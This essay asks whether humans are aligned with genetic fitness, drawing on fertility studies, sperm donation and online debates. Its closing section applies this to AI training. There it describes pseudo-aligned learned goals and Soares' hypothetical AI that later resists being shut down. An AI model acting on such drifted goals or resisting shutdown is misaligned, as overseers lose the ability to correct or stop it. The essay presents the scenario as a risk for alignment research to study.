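Demographers call this effect momentum, and UN DESA expects it to account for 79% of population growth by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people. Annual births have already started to fall, from 146.1 million in 2012 to 132.1 million in 2023, according to IFFS Lens, an atlas of UN data.

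Neither trend shows how well people are aligned with the fitness of their genes. If every couple in the world had half as many children, no allele would become more or less common, just as in the earlier example of bad weather. Low fertility is evidence of misalignment only if people pass up opportunities to leave more descendants than their neighbours. Researchers have looked for such opportunities mainly among the rich.

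### Vining's problem

In *Social versus reproductive success*, Vining (1986) took the basic claim of sociobiology to be that individuals exploit favourable environments to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. This implies that wealthy and successful people, whose environments are favourable, should have more children. Vining found that in modern urban societies they had fewer. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising. Sociobiologists most often cited these people to support their claim.

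The claim has more support in small-scale and traditional societies. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* describes many studies of these societies in which wealthier people, especially men, have more children. There are many exceptions, particularly where people depend on markets.

More recent data complicate Vining's side of the comparison. Kolk (2023), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, used Swedish tax records to add up the income that people born between 1940 and 1970 received from age 20 to 60. Men with higher incomes had more children in every cohort. Among women, the relationship changed from negative in the earlier cohorts to positive in the later ones. Kolk's summary for general readers, *Income and fertility*, explains that women with little or no income had the most children among those born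 in the 1940s, but the fewest in later cohorts. These incomes include parental leave pay and child allowances, which raise mothers' totals. If only earnings from work are counted, the relationship for women turns positive only among those born in the 1970s.

Other rich countries show parts of the same pattern. *Higher incomes are increasingly associated with higher fertility* (van Wijk) found that income became a stronger predictor of births for both sexes in the Netherlands between 2008 and 2022. *Positive effects of his and her income on first births* (Gil-Hernández, Vignoli and colleagues, 2026) followed taxpayers in Tuscany and found that a childless married couple had a 12% chance of a first child in a given year if both partners had low incomes and a 19% chance if both had high ones. At those rates, 47% of the poorer couples and 65% of the richer ones would be parents within five years.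 In the United States, higher-income husbands have more children but higher-income wives have fewer, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The More Things Change*.

Vining's problem also covered measured aptitudes, but the Swedish data contradict him outright on these. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers' test scores from military conscription with how many children they had. Men in the lowest-scoring category had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest had 0.14 more.

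So the inverse relationship that troubled Vining doesn't hold in all modern societies. But a positive relationship doesn't show that people use their wealth to have as many descendants as they can. Much of the Swedish pattern comes from childlessness among the poor, and people with two to four children have the highest lifetime incomes. Van Wijk found that income mattered mainly for first births and much less for later ones.

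Some of the effect may also come from partners' choices. The Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich* cites a finding that 85% of men aged 25 to 34 in Tokyo's lowest income group were unmarried in 2003, compared with 35% in the highest. The poorer men may have wanted children just as much as the richer ones.

### Do small families pay off later?

A rich couple with two children might still be serving their fitness in the long run. The money and education they pass on might help their children produce so many grandchildren and great-grandchildren that the couple ends up with more descendants than if they had had a larger family. Several theorists have built models in which this happens. The benefit has to be large, because a couple with two children can match a couple with four only if each child leaves twice as many descendants.

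In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the idea on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used official registers to trace these people's descendants to the end of 2009, and studied how the size of the family a person was born into affected later generations.

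The economic half of the idea held up. People from families of one or two children did better than people from families of seven or more, even after Goodman and colleagues adjusted for the parents' social class:

| Outcome | Advantage of families with 1–2 children over 7 or more | Advantage of professional and managerial families over unskilled manual ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School marks | 0.33 | 0.41 |
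| Entering university | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| Family income | 0.21 | 0.77 |

The units are standard deviations, so an advantage of 0.33 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The benefits of a small family were largest when the parents already had high status. Most of these benefits were still detectable two generations later, though much weaker. Family size explained an extra 2.0% of the variation in education among the people born in the hospital, and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

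The reproductive half of the prediction failed, since descendants of small families were no more likely to marry and did not have more children. To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have and multiplied this by relatedness. For example, a childless granddaughter of 25 who could expect 1.6 children would add 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 to her grandparent's score. People from families of seven or more scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than people from families of one or two. This difference is small, but it is in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. It is also a difference per person, so it adds to the advantage that large families already had from having more children.

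The number of children a person had correlated with the score at 0.84. Some correlation was inevitable, since nobody has grandchildren without having children, so the shape of the relationship is more informative. The score rose in a straight line across the whole range of family sizes. If having few children were better for long-term fitness, the score would have levelled off or fallen as the number of children rose. The number of children that maximised long-term fitness was therefore far above the 1.7 that people in the study had on average.

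This is good evidence that Swedes of that period did not limit their family size in a way that maximised their fitness. But it comes from one part of one country with a generous welfare state, which may protect large families from hardship. People who had one child may also have differed in health or circumstances from those who had five, so we can't tell from this evidence what would have happened if they had had five too. A defender of the theory could also say that inherited wealth matters most in a famine or a war, and Sweden had neither in those decades, but then the benefit of having fewer children would depend on disasters that most of these families never faced.

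### Contraception, cost and custom

Contraception is the most familiar explanation. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and looked after the resulting babies left descendants whether or not they had planned to, so there was little selection for a strong wish for a particular number of children. With reliable contraception, the desire for sex often no longer leads to children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* classes this as "adaptive lag", a version of the mismatch that traps mayflies.

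Modern contraception explains how people avoid having children better than it explains why they want fewer. French couples began to limit their families in the late eighteenth century, mostly by withdrawal, long before the pill. Israel, where modern contraception is easy to get, still has nearly three births per woman. Something other than access to contraception must determine how many children couples choose to have.

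One source of low fertility is the cost of raising a child who can compete. Evolutionary researchers call this the trade-off between quantity and quality. In a farming village, children help to support themselves and relatives help to look after them. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, modernisation removes both kinds of help, while skilled jobs demand long and expensive schooling. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan suggested that people evolved to seek wealth and status for themselves and their children because these once led reliably to more surviving descendants. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's prospects, but nearly every child survives anyway. The Swedish results fit this account well, since small families gained income and education but not descendants.

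Kaplan's account explains less well why some people have no children. Raising one very successful child still requires having a child, yet Gil-Hernández and colleagues note that about a quarter of Italian women born around 1975 remained childless. Some could not conceive, some never found a partner, and others preferred a different life.

Customs also spread from person to person, and can spread faster than the economic conditions that suit them. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found an example in Brazil, where the television network Globo reached different areas in different years. Its soap operas showed families much smaller than real ones, and women had fewer children in areas that received the signal. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Soap operas don't change the cost of school or the availability of contraceptives, so they probably lowered fertility by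 changing what kind of family people thought normal or attractive.

People plausibly evolved to copy those with high status, because such people often knew something useful. If the most admired people now have one child or none, the same tendency spreads small families. On this account, culture has a large influence on fertility, but it works through evolved psychology. This may also explain why a decline that starts among the educated can spread to people who gain little economically from having fewer children.

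These explanations can all be true. Contraception makes small families easy, competition for good jobs gives parents a reason to want them, and everyone else copies those parents. But the explanations imply different things about what people want. If contraception alone explained low fertility, people would have no particular view about how many children they wanted, whereas if cost alone explained it, they would want many and be unable to afford them.

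### How many children people want

Éva Beaujouan and Caroline Berghammer (2019) compared how many children women born in the early 1970s intended to have in total, as reported in their early twenties, with how many the same generation had by about age 40. The study covered 19 European countries and the United States. In every country, women had fewer children on average than they had intended, and more of them were childless than had intended to be.

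In 2025 the UN Population Fund published a survey of more than 14,000 adults in 14 countries. Some 39% said that financial limits had affected, or would affect, their ability to have the family they wanted, and 31% of those over 50 said they had fewer children than they wanted. These answers may not reflect people's real reasons or wishes, because money is a more comfortable reason to give than a preference for free time, and people asked about their ideal family may describe what they think sounds normal. Costs alone also can't explain the long decline in fertility, since parents in 1963 were much poorer than parents today and had more than twice as many children.

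Still, part of today's low fertility reflects circumstances that stop people from having children they want. Failing to have children for this reason is little evidence of what people are aiming at, just as losing a nest to a flood doesn't make an oystercatcher misaligned with its genes.

The number of children people want is better evidence. In 2023, Americans told the polling company Gallup that the ideal family had 2.7 children on average. Fertility would be well above replacement if every couple had that many, but a healthy couple in a rich country could raise far more. Children in these larger families would be less likely to attend university, but there is no sign in the Swedish data that they would leave fewer descendants. Most people want some children, but after having them, they value other things more than another child.

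### Sperm donors as a test of motive

Raising children takes money and years of work, so a person might want many descendants and still stop at two. A sperm donor avoids most of that expense and work. In the United Kingdom, one donor is allowed to help up to ten families. If each family has two children using his sperm, he has 20 biological children, each as closely related to him as a biological child he raised. A man who wanted only to spread his genes would be eager to donate.

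Very few men donate sperm. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that sperm banks pay donors, whereas eager donors would pay the banks. Men have reasons to hesitate, such as embarrassment, medical screening and the prospect of a grown child contacting them eighteen years later, and many never consider donating. But these drawbacks are small compared with having 20 children, and men accept greater ones for a promotion. Egg donation is a less useful test because it involves weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation.

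Some men do seek large numbers of offspring. The Dutch donor Jonathan Meijer had fathered at least 550 children by 2023, when a court in The Hague barred him from donating to more parents. The court found that he had misled earlier parents about how many children he had. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indiana, secretly used his own sperm on patients in the 1970s and 1980s, and DNA tests later identified more than 90 of his children. In 2024 Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, announced that he had more than 100 biological children through donation.

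In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell used such cases to argue that at least some people strongly pursue their genetic fitness, even at the risk of prison. TekhneMakre agreed that Cline and the most prolific donors mostly or probably count as examples, but thought such people were very rare.

Even the most prolific sperm donors may not have been motivated mainly by a desire to pass on their genes. Meijer said he wanted to help people who longed for a child, and Durov said he was proud to have helped relieve a shortage of healthy sperm. These may not be their only motives, since vanity, competitiveness or a taste for deceiving people could also lead a man to father a huge number of children. Surveys of ordinary donors also find mixed motives, and a 2013 review by Uschi Van den Broeck and colleagues lists helping others, being paid and a wish for genetic fatherhood among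 them. So some men do want to pass on their genes, but that desire is rarely strong enough to make them donate without other inducements.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a safe treatment that would replace all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery, leaving her personality unchanged and protecting her from every illness. They expect that most parents would eventually want it for their children, even though it would end the parents' genetic line. Nobody can check this prediction, and some parents would surely refuse, but it is reasonable because people already raise adopted and donor-conceived children with devotion.

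### How selection may respond

If some people have more children than others for partly genetic reasons, selection is already acting on whatever makes them differ. Animal breeders have a simple formula for the result, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from the summed effects of individual alleles.

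Here the trait is the number of children itself. Take 100 women with an average of 1.8 children and a variance of 1.6:

| Children per woman | Women | Children in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 36 | 72 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |

The average woman has 1.8 children, but the average child has a mother with 2.69. The 20 childless women are nobody's mother, while the ten women with four or five children are the mothers of 42 of the 180 children. S is therefore 2.69 − 1.8 = 0.89, which is also the variance divided by the mean. If heritability is 0.2, and the same figures apply to fathers, then

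R = 0.2 × 0.89 = 0.18

All else being equal, the next generation would average 1.98 children, and the one after that about 2.14, which is just above replacement. Fisher's theorem gives the same first increase of 0.18, which is the additive genetic variance in offspring number (0.2 × 1.6) divided by the mean. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that UN projections leave out this process, and that world population will therefore grow larger than the UN expects.

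The result depends heavily on the heritability. Twin studies estimate it by comparing how similar family sizes are between identical twins and between fraternal twins. Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen studied Danish twins in 1999 and found genetic influences that differed in strength between men and women and between generations. Felix Tropf and colleagues measured common genetic variants directly in about 6,800 British and Dutch women in 2015, and attributed about 10% of the variation in number of children to them. With that figure, R would be 0.09. A much larger study by Nicola Barban and colleagues (2016) found 12 places in the genome associated with the timing of first births or the number of children, which together explained less than 1% of the variation. This suggests that fertility is heritable through a very large number of small effects.

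The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that all else is equal. World fertility fell by 3.0 between 1963 and 2023, or about 1.5 per generation, roughly eight times as fast as the rise in the example. If alleles push fertility up by 0.18 while new customs push it down by 0.5, the average falls from 1.8 to 1.48, and birth rates alone would not reveal the genetic change. Fisher would have called the fall of 0.5 deterioration of the environment. Culture can also change which alleles matter. An allele that makes people careless with contraceptives raises fertility when the usual method is a daily pill, but may do nothing once most people use an implant that lasts for years. The Danish results suggest that such changes are common.

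Culture doesn't always work against selection. Children also learn from their parents, so a custom of having large families can spread in the same way as an allele if the children keep it. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024. This growth required no genetic change. It happened mainly because the Amish have many children and most of the children stay in the community.

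There is some direct evidence of genetic change. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues studied parish records from Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, where women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years. They concluded that much of the fall was genetic. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants associated with more education had fewer children, and that these variants had therefore become slightly rarer over the twentieth century.

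Goodman and colleagues describe selection for earlier first births as one of the most consistent findings in the field, but their data show why it may not last. Starting early helps a lineage if it leads to more children, or if the population is growing. If every couple has 1.8 children, a lineage with a 25-year generation time shrinks to 66% of its size in a century, compared with 73% for one with a 33-year generation time.

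Selection on family size doesn't favour any particular motive. One woman may have four children because she loves babies, another because her religion forbids contraception, and a third because she often forgets to take the pill. If these dispositions are equally heritable and the women's children do equally well, all three dispositions spread at the same rate.

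## What would an organism have to do to count as aligned?

A woman who has four children because she loves babies and a woman who has four because she forgets her pills spread their alleles equally well, and neither need care about alleles at all. If we judge by results, they are equally aligned with the fitness of their genes. If we judge by aims, neither is. People who argue about whether humans are aligned often use different standards without saying so. There are at least five:

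- Motive: the organism wants copies of its genes for their own sake.
- Ancestral behaviour: it acts as a fitness maximiser would in the environment that selected it.
- Opportunity: it comes near the best reproductive outcome now available to it.
- Lineage: it belongs to a lineage that persists and grows.
- Robustness: its drives stay tied to fitness as its powers increase.

Three organisms from earlier sections get very different results:

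| Standard | Fig wasp laying eggs | Ant with a fluke, clinging to a petal | Person in a rich country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motive | No | No | Rarely |
| Ancestral behaviour | Yes, closely | No | Probably in part |
| Opportunity | Yes, closely | No | Usually far from it |
| Lineage | Species persists | Species persists | Humanity has grown, but many family lines end |
| Robustness | Untested | Untested | The link is weakening |

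The fig wasp does well even though, as far as anyone knows, it has no idea of offspring. The infected ant fails the ancestral standard, even though flukes are nothing new, because a fitness maximiser would go home to her nest. Her species persists because its queens keep reproducing. Neither species has to be growing to count as aligned, since no population can grow forever and a standard that demanded lasting growth would fail almost everything alive.

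An organism can meet one of these standards and fail another. In the doomed population described earlier, carriers of the harmful allele took the better of their two options even though their lineage was going extinct. An animal with the right goal can also be less likely to achieve it than an animal with additional goals. The animal that wanted only to survive misjudged the risk of going hungry, so it survived less often than one that also liked eating.

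### Judging by numbers

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* uses the lineage standard, giving a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score above 10,000. The present human population of 8.3 billion is about 28,000 times that of an ape species with 300,000 members. Cannell judges by the outcome because a brain's goals are too complicated to write down and compare with fitness directly. Humans would fail this standard by going extinct, for example if they became so intelligent that they stopped reproducing.

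Cannell argues that if such failures were common, we should find traces such as the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs. But a reply in the comments suggests that there might be no ruins because intelligence is rare, or because intelligent species usually stop being biological soon after they appear. If either is true, the missing ruins are weak evidence of how often intelligent species stop reproducing. Cannell acknowledges that we couldn't have found ourselves in a species that had already died out, which also makes human survival weaker evidence.

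The score also depends on what we count. One commenter proposed the total body mass of a species, by which only cattle beat humans. Cattle score well because people breed them for food, so a lineage can flourish for reasons that have little to do with what its members want. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, a 2024 post by the pseudonymous tailcalled, similarly notes that bacteria or trees arguably make up more of all life than humans do.

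### What people could have done

TekhneMakre used the opportunity standard in reply to Cannell, arguing that people could make their genes much more common than they do, and that they often know this and choose not to. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell answered that individual failure is normal, since in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce. TekhneMakre then asked whether an individual that failed would have reproduced more just by trying. A male elephant seal that fights for mates all his life and always loses has been trying, unlike a man who never thinks of visiting a sperm bank.

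We can put rough numbers on the difference. In the earlier example of two wasps sharing a fig, a mother who had 10 sons instead of the ideal 25 achieved 91% of the best possible score. A British man who raises two children could have 20 more by donating sperm to ten families, so without donating he achieves 2 out of 22, or 9%. Few men want to donate, so any one of them has this opportunity, though there wouldn't be enough recipients if every man wanted to.

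Cannell didn't think the reason for a failure to reproduce mattered. He argued that, in evolutionary terms, dying young and choosing not to reproduce are just failures of different organs. That is true if we are only counting gene copies. TekhneMakre answered that the reason matters because it shows what the person is trying to do.

TekhneMakre also had an explanation for the 8 billion people. Technology lets people do almost anything they want, and for now one result is more human DNA. A society that cared only about building cathedrals would also need farmers and healthy masons, so its population might grow for centuries. To find out what people want, we should look at what they do once they no longer need a larger population.

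Cannell objected that this relies on predictions about the future, when only the historical record should count. TekhneMakre replied that people's stated intentions are already part of the record. Cannell gave an example himself in the comments on his own post, where he hoped people would eventually decouple from their genes, since "Otherwise it's just be fruitful and multiply, forever". When TekhneMakre called this misalignment, Cannell agreed that he was somewhat misaligned with the spread of literal DNA, though not completely, because he was about to have a child. He added that his own misalignment hardly mattered, because he is not a species.

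By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had concluded that evolution has no utility function (a ranking of possible futures from better to worse) for people to be misaligned with. A computer search for fast chip layouts reliably finds them but has no preferences about what happens to the world afterwards, and natural selection is similar. TekhneMakre still thought people were selection-misaligned, in the sense explained earlier. Cannell continued to describe evolution as an optimiser with a utility function. They never settled whether evolution has one, but the question matters less than it seems, because neither the number of people alive nor the number of men who donate sperm depends on the answer.

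### Would you agree to be replaced?

Nate Soares tests the motive standard with a thought experiment in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at what the enjoyment does for your fitness, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that losing the enjoyment would make you less attractive, they will also make you more attractive by exactly enough to compensate. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares expects that you wouldn't.

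The other offer is to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as well as those atoms can. To a pure fitness maximiser this would be about the best offer imaginable, but most people would find it abhorrent. Fear of death may explain part of that reaction. But Soares says he would gladly be replaced by something that pursued his own values as well as possible, so he objects to what this replacement would pursue.

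Refusing either offer shows only that fitness isn't all a person wants. A devoted father might also refuse to let a perfect parent replace him, but we wouldn't conclude that he doesn't care about his children. Soares claims no more than this. He accepts that most people care very much about their children, but says they regularly trade fitness against other things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* gives a grimmer example of pure maximisation. A woman past childbearing would look after her grandchildren until illness made her a net drain on the family, then kill herself. By Hamilton's rule, if her share of the food would allow her daughter to raise one more child, the grandmother's inclusive fitness would rise by the equivalent of half an offspring. Families that nurse a dying grandmother aren't trying to do this calculation, so their care for her isn't an error in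 it.

Soares considers the objection that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, because evolution would already have made it. The objection is more convincing for the past than for the present. Today a strong inborn dislike of contraception might greatly increase fitness, and selection has had only a few generations to favour it.

### Did our ancestors do any better?

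People look more aligned by the ancestral standard, because behavior that only modern technology made possible doesn't count against them. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that they need this allowance less than we might think. In his view, people evolved to want sex, children and many other things, and to weigh these against one another according to circumstances, rather than simply evolving to want sex and then discovering contraception.

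His evidence is that people limited their families long before modern contraception. *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which he quotes, describes foraging societies in which parents killed or abandoned some of their newborns. The Ache of Paraguay did this to about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, generally want fewer children than farmers, whose children can work.

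A fitness maximiser might sometimes have done the same. Suppose a mother's two-year-old has an 80% chance of growing up if she cares only for that child, but each child's chance falls to 35% if she also keeps a new baby. She can expect 0.8 surviving children if she gives up the baby and 0.7 if she keeps it. But nobody has measured these chances for our ancestors, and recent foragers may differ from them. According to the book, Ache parents also put their own welfare above their children's. This could increase their fitness if healthy parents raise more children later, or their own welfare could be another thing that people trade against fitness.

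Sotala is right that people have never cared only about reproduction, but the link between their drives and how many descendants they leave could still have weakened. Forager populations that lasted must have replaced themselves on average, however few children their members wanted. Today, couples who stop at one child rarely do so to protect that child's chance of survival.

### What counts as a copy of a gene?

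In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even the desire for children isn't a desire to spread genes. Their evidence is the imagined treatment described earlier, which would replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and protect her from disease. If most parents would welcome it, they care about their children and not about DNA. Some people say they care about their genes, but Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some of them just want to beat the competition, and would compete over DNA-free children if everyone had them.

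The pseudonymous peralice replies in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) that this mixes up two meanings of "gene". A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA, while a Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. Mendelian genes are the kind that matters for selection. If selection favoured the molecule, organisms should fill their cells with spare copies of their genomes, which would take few resources to make. They don't, and some cells even get rid of their DNA. Human red blood cells lose their nuclei, as do neurons in one species of tiny wasp. Doubling the DNA in every cell of a man's body would double the number of copies of his genes, but it wouldn't give him more children.

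Price's equation supports peralice here, because it tracks how far offspring resemble their parents in some trait and never mentions DNA. Whether the treatment would harm the parents' fitness therefore depends on what the child would pass on, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify:

| What the treated child passes on | Parents' DNA | Parents' heritable traits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, because she can't have children | Ends | End |
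| The same inherited information in a new material | Ends | Continue |
| A standard version that everyone receives | Ends | Whatever was distinctive ends |

Parents who accepted the treatment in the version where the information continued would show only that they don't care about a molecule. The other two versions are better tests, though parents might well accept those too if the alternative was a serious disease. But many couples try IVF with their own eggs and sperm before they consider a donor, which suggests that they care about passing on something of themselves.

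One commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* pointed out that we can't tell from the history of life whether the right criterion is copies in literal DNA or copies in anything that works like DNA. Selection for either would have produced the same history, because the two have always coincided. If people one day replaced their DNA or uploaded their minds to computers, they would score zero by the first criterion and perhaps very highly by the second.

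Peralice's word "trait" isn't quite right either. Viruses and pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome can spread without giving the organism any useful trait, as conceded in a footnote to the post. More accurately, selection acts on inherited differences, which have so far nearly always been differences in DNA.

Peralice goes on to claim that most people want their genes to spread, because they want a future with many people who resemble them. This switches standards, because wanting the human lineage to continue is different from wanting one's own alleles to become more common than other people's. Any two humans have nearly identical DNA, so a future full of people would preserve what we have in common whether or not a particular person left descendants. TekhneMakre reported feeling revulsion at the logical conclusion of wanting one's own alleles to spread, a humanity made up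 only of copies of TekhneMakre.

### Drives and growing powers

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the gap between human drives and fitness to widen. Whenever a new technology has offered people more of what they like, such as tastier food or sex without pregnancy, they have taken it regardless of the effect on their fitness. On this view, people fall a little further short of the robustness standard with each such invention.

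Technology has also greatly increased fitness, since vaccines and clean water save children who would once have died. Peralice argues that our supposedly misaligned drives produced industry and the population explosion, so people with a much stronger urge to reproduce might have ended up with a smaller population. A commenter objected that nobody could measure this, whereas we can easily see that people have far fewer children than they could.

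The suggestion also can't explain why our urge to reproduce is no stronger than it is. A stronger urge that gave its carriers more surviving children than their neighbours would have spread, even if it delayed the steam engine by a thousand years. Either a moderate urge had some advantage for the people who had it, or the mutations for a stronger one never arose.

New powers also raise the standard that people have to meet. Sperm banks let an ordinary man have dozens of children without raising any of them, so a man with two is further from his best available outcome than he would have been before sperm banks, even if his desires are the same.

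In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell imagines that one medieval person magically took over the world and remade it as they liked. He puts the chance that the result would still score reasonably well for fitness at between 50% and 90%. That leaves a large risk of failure, even though he considers humans an alignment success. He is more confident about whole populations because individual differences tend to average out, and he thinks a population can be perfectly aligned even if almost none of its members are.

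Suppose each of 10,000 people does something that adds one copy of a gene and also pursues a private project that is equally likely to add or remove ten copies. Any one person's total is +11 or −9, so it depends mostly on luck. Across the whole group, the steady contributions add 10,000 copies, while the projects mostly cancel out and typically change the total by about 1,000 either way.

The effects of people's projects cancel out only if the projects are unrelated. If a new invention makes each project remove two copies on average, the group's expected total falls to −10,000. Contraception is such an invention, because it appeals to millions of people for the same reasons. A large population therefore protects against eccentric desires much better than it protects against desires that nearly everyone has.

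### Rebelling against one's genes

The idea that people can act against their genes is older than the debate about alignment. In *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins wrote that our brains are "separate and independent enough from our genes to rebel against them", and that we do so in a small way every time we use contraception. Arnon Grunberg quotes the passage in *Rebellion*.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), built a programme of self-reform on this idea. He thinks we exist because our ancestors were good vehicles for copying genes, and that most people wrongly suppose genes exist to make copies of us. Genes also don't preserve us for long, so even someone who wanted to live on through them would get little from their success. A child gets half of a parent's genes, and the expected share halves with each generation. After thirty generations, the expected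 share through any one line of descent is less than a billionth. Dawkins, whom Stanovich quotes, thought it quite probable that Elizabeth II carried none of the genes of her ancestor William the Conqueror.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in a review also called *The Robot's Rebellion*, explains how the interests of genes and their vehicles can diverge. Genes control a bacterium closely by fixing its response to each situation. An animal that lives longer in a more varied world needs more freedom, much as engineers had to give a Mars rover general goals and some intelligence because their signals took too long to arrive. A machine that pursues general goals can do things that its makers wouldn't have chosen. Prospect's *What drives the human* reports that Stanovich calls behaviour evolutionarily rational if it serves the genes, and instrumentally rational if it achieves the vehicle's own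 goals.

It is hard to say what interests a bacterium would have apart from reproduction, but an animal that can feel does have such interests. A hungry mouse is better off after a meal whether or not it ever breeds. Selection favours painful hunger because the pain gets mice to eat, and would favour worse pain if that led to more surviving young, although the mice would be more miserable. Selection also favours pleasures that fade, because people then keep striving. What is good for an animal that can feel overlaps with what spreads its genes, because both usually require it to stay alive and well, but the two aren't the same.

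"Rebellion" is a misleading word for most contraception. A couple who use contraception because they want sex, sleep and a comfortable home are following inherited desires. The word better suits someone who thinks about an inherited desire, rejects it and acts on that decision, though even that person is using an ability to reason that evolved.

Blackmore accepts most of Stanovich's account but asks why anyone should take the vehicle's side. She ended her own book with the words "there is no one to rebel", and Stanovich agrees with her that there is no inner self in charge of the brain. Without one, she argues, a reasoning person might just as well put the whole ecosystem first, or great works of science and literature.

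One answer, from a commenter in the discussion *Stanovich, The Robot's Rebellion, review*, is that Stanovich takes the individual to be the vehicle, so the individual wants whatever the vehicle wants. This seems enough to show that organisms have interests of their own, since a mouse doesn't need an inner self to be hungry. But it doesn't answer Blackmore's question about what people should care about most. Some people put an ecosystem or a work of art before their own welfare, and they are no more aligned with their genes than people who put their comfort first.

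### Is the question a category mistake?

Under the five standards, we compare organisms with a criterion, and an organism can fall short of a criterion that nobody set, just as a river can be too shallow for a ship. Some people think that asking whether organisms are aligned with fitness makes no sense. One commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* wrote that we can never be misaligned with natural selection because "it's just what's happening". Selection as a process will go on whatever people do, because some of them will leave more descendants than others, but they can still fall short of the criterion.

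A more technical version of the objection is that fitness only measures selection. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness and argues that each one measures how intense selection is, and that biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. Sotala's argument about the moth breeder and the toxin-making bacteria is similar. If this objection is right, we have no reason to expect organisms to want fitness. But the opportunity and lineage standards require only a measure. The motive standard doesn't need selection to have had a target either, because a person can want to have more descendants than anyone else, whatever selection favoured in the past.

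Another commenter on the dialogue complained that the debate confuses the inclusive fitness of organisms with the frequency of alleles. The complaint is fair, since the two can differ, as in a male fly with a chromosome that kills half his sperm. The same commenter observed that human genes have been copied a great many times without giving people any desire to copy them. If a machine worked that well, an engineer wouldn't normally call it defective for not knowing its purpose, but she might worry about what it would do if it learned that purpose and had different goals.

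## What does the evolutionary case show about training AI?

AI researchers became interested in evolution because they worried that a machine could learn its purpose but have other goals. Most AI systems today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's score. Natural selection also worked by something like a single score, yet the people it produced mostly care about things other than that score. How much this should worry AI developers depends on how similar the two processes are.

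### From an analogy to a forecast

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Like the philosophers who wrote about plankton, they distinguish what something is for from what it is trying to do. On their account, most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to do anything, because they only run responses that selection favoured. A human brain searches for plans that achieve its goals, so people can do things that are new to evolution, such as building computers, and can decide not to have children. A trained AI system might also search for ways to achieve a goal, and that goal might differ from the score its developers used to train it.

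Suppose developers train a program to reach the door in a maze, and all the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. A program that heads for doors and a program that heads for anything red get the same score. In a maze with blue doors and red boxes, the red-seeking program will still navigate well, but it will go to a box. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned. In a footnote, they offered evolution as an illustration and, to some extent, an "existence proof", but wrote that they didn't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

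By 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were using the analogy to forecast that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its alignment. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls human evolution "our one data point" on what happens when an optimisation process produces general intelligence. Yudkowsky explained the difference by arguing that experience corrects false beliefs in any environment. For example, a hunter who is wrong about where deer drink will go hungry. He argued that nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits the criterion in the training environment but departs from it elsewhere.

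In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to let its operators shut it down. The training seems to work. Later the AI's abilities spread to fields such as physics and bioengineering, and it begins to resist being shut down, because shutdown would interfere with almost any goal it might have. Soares calls this kind of change a "sharp left turn".

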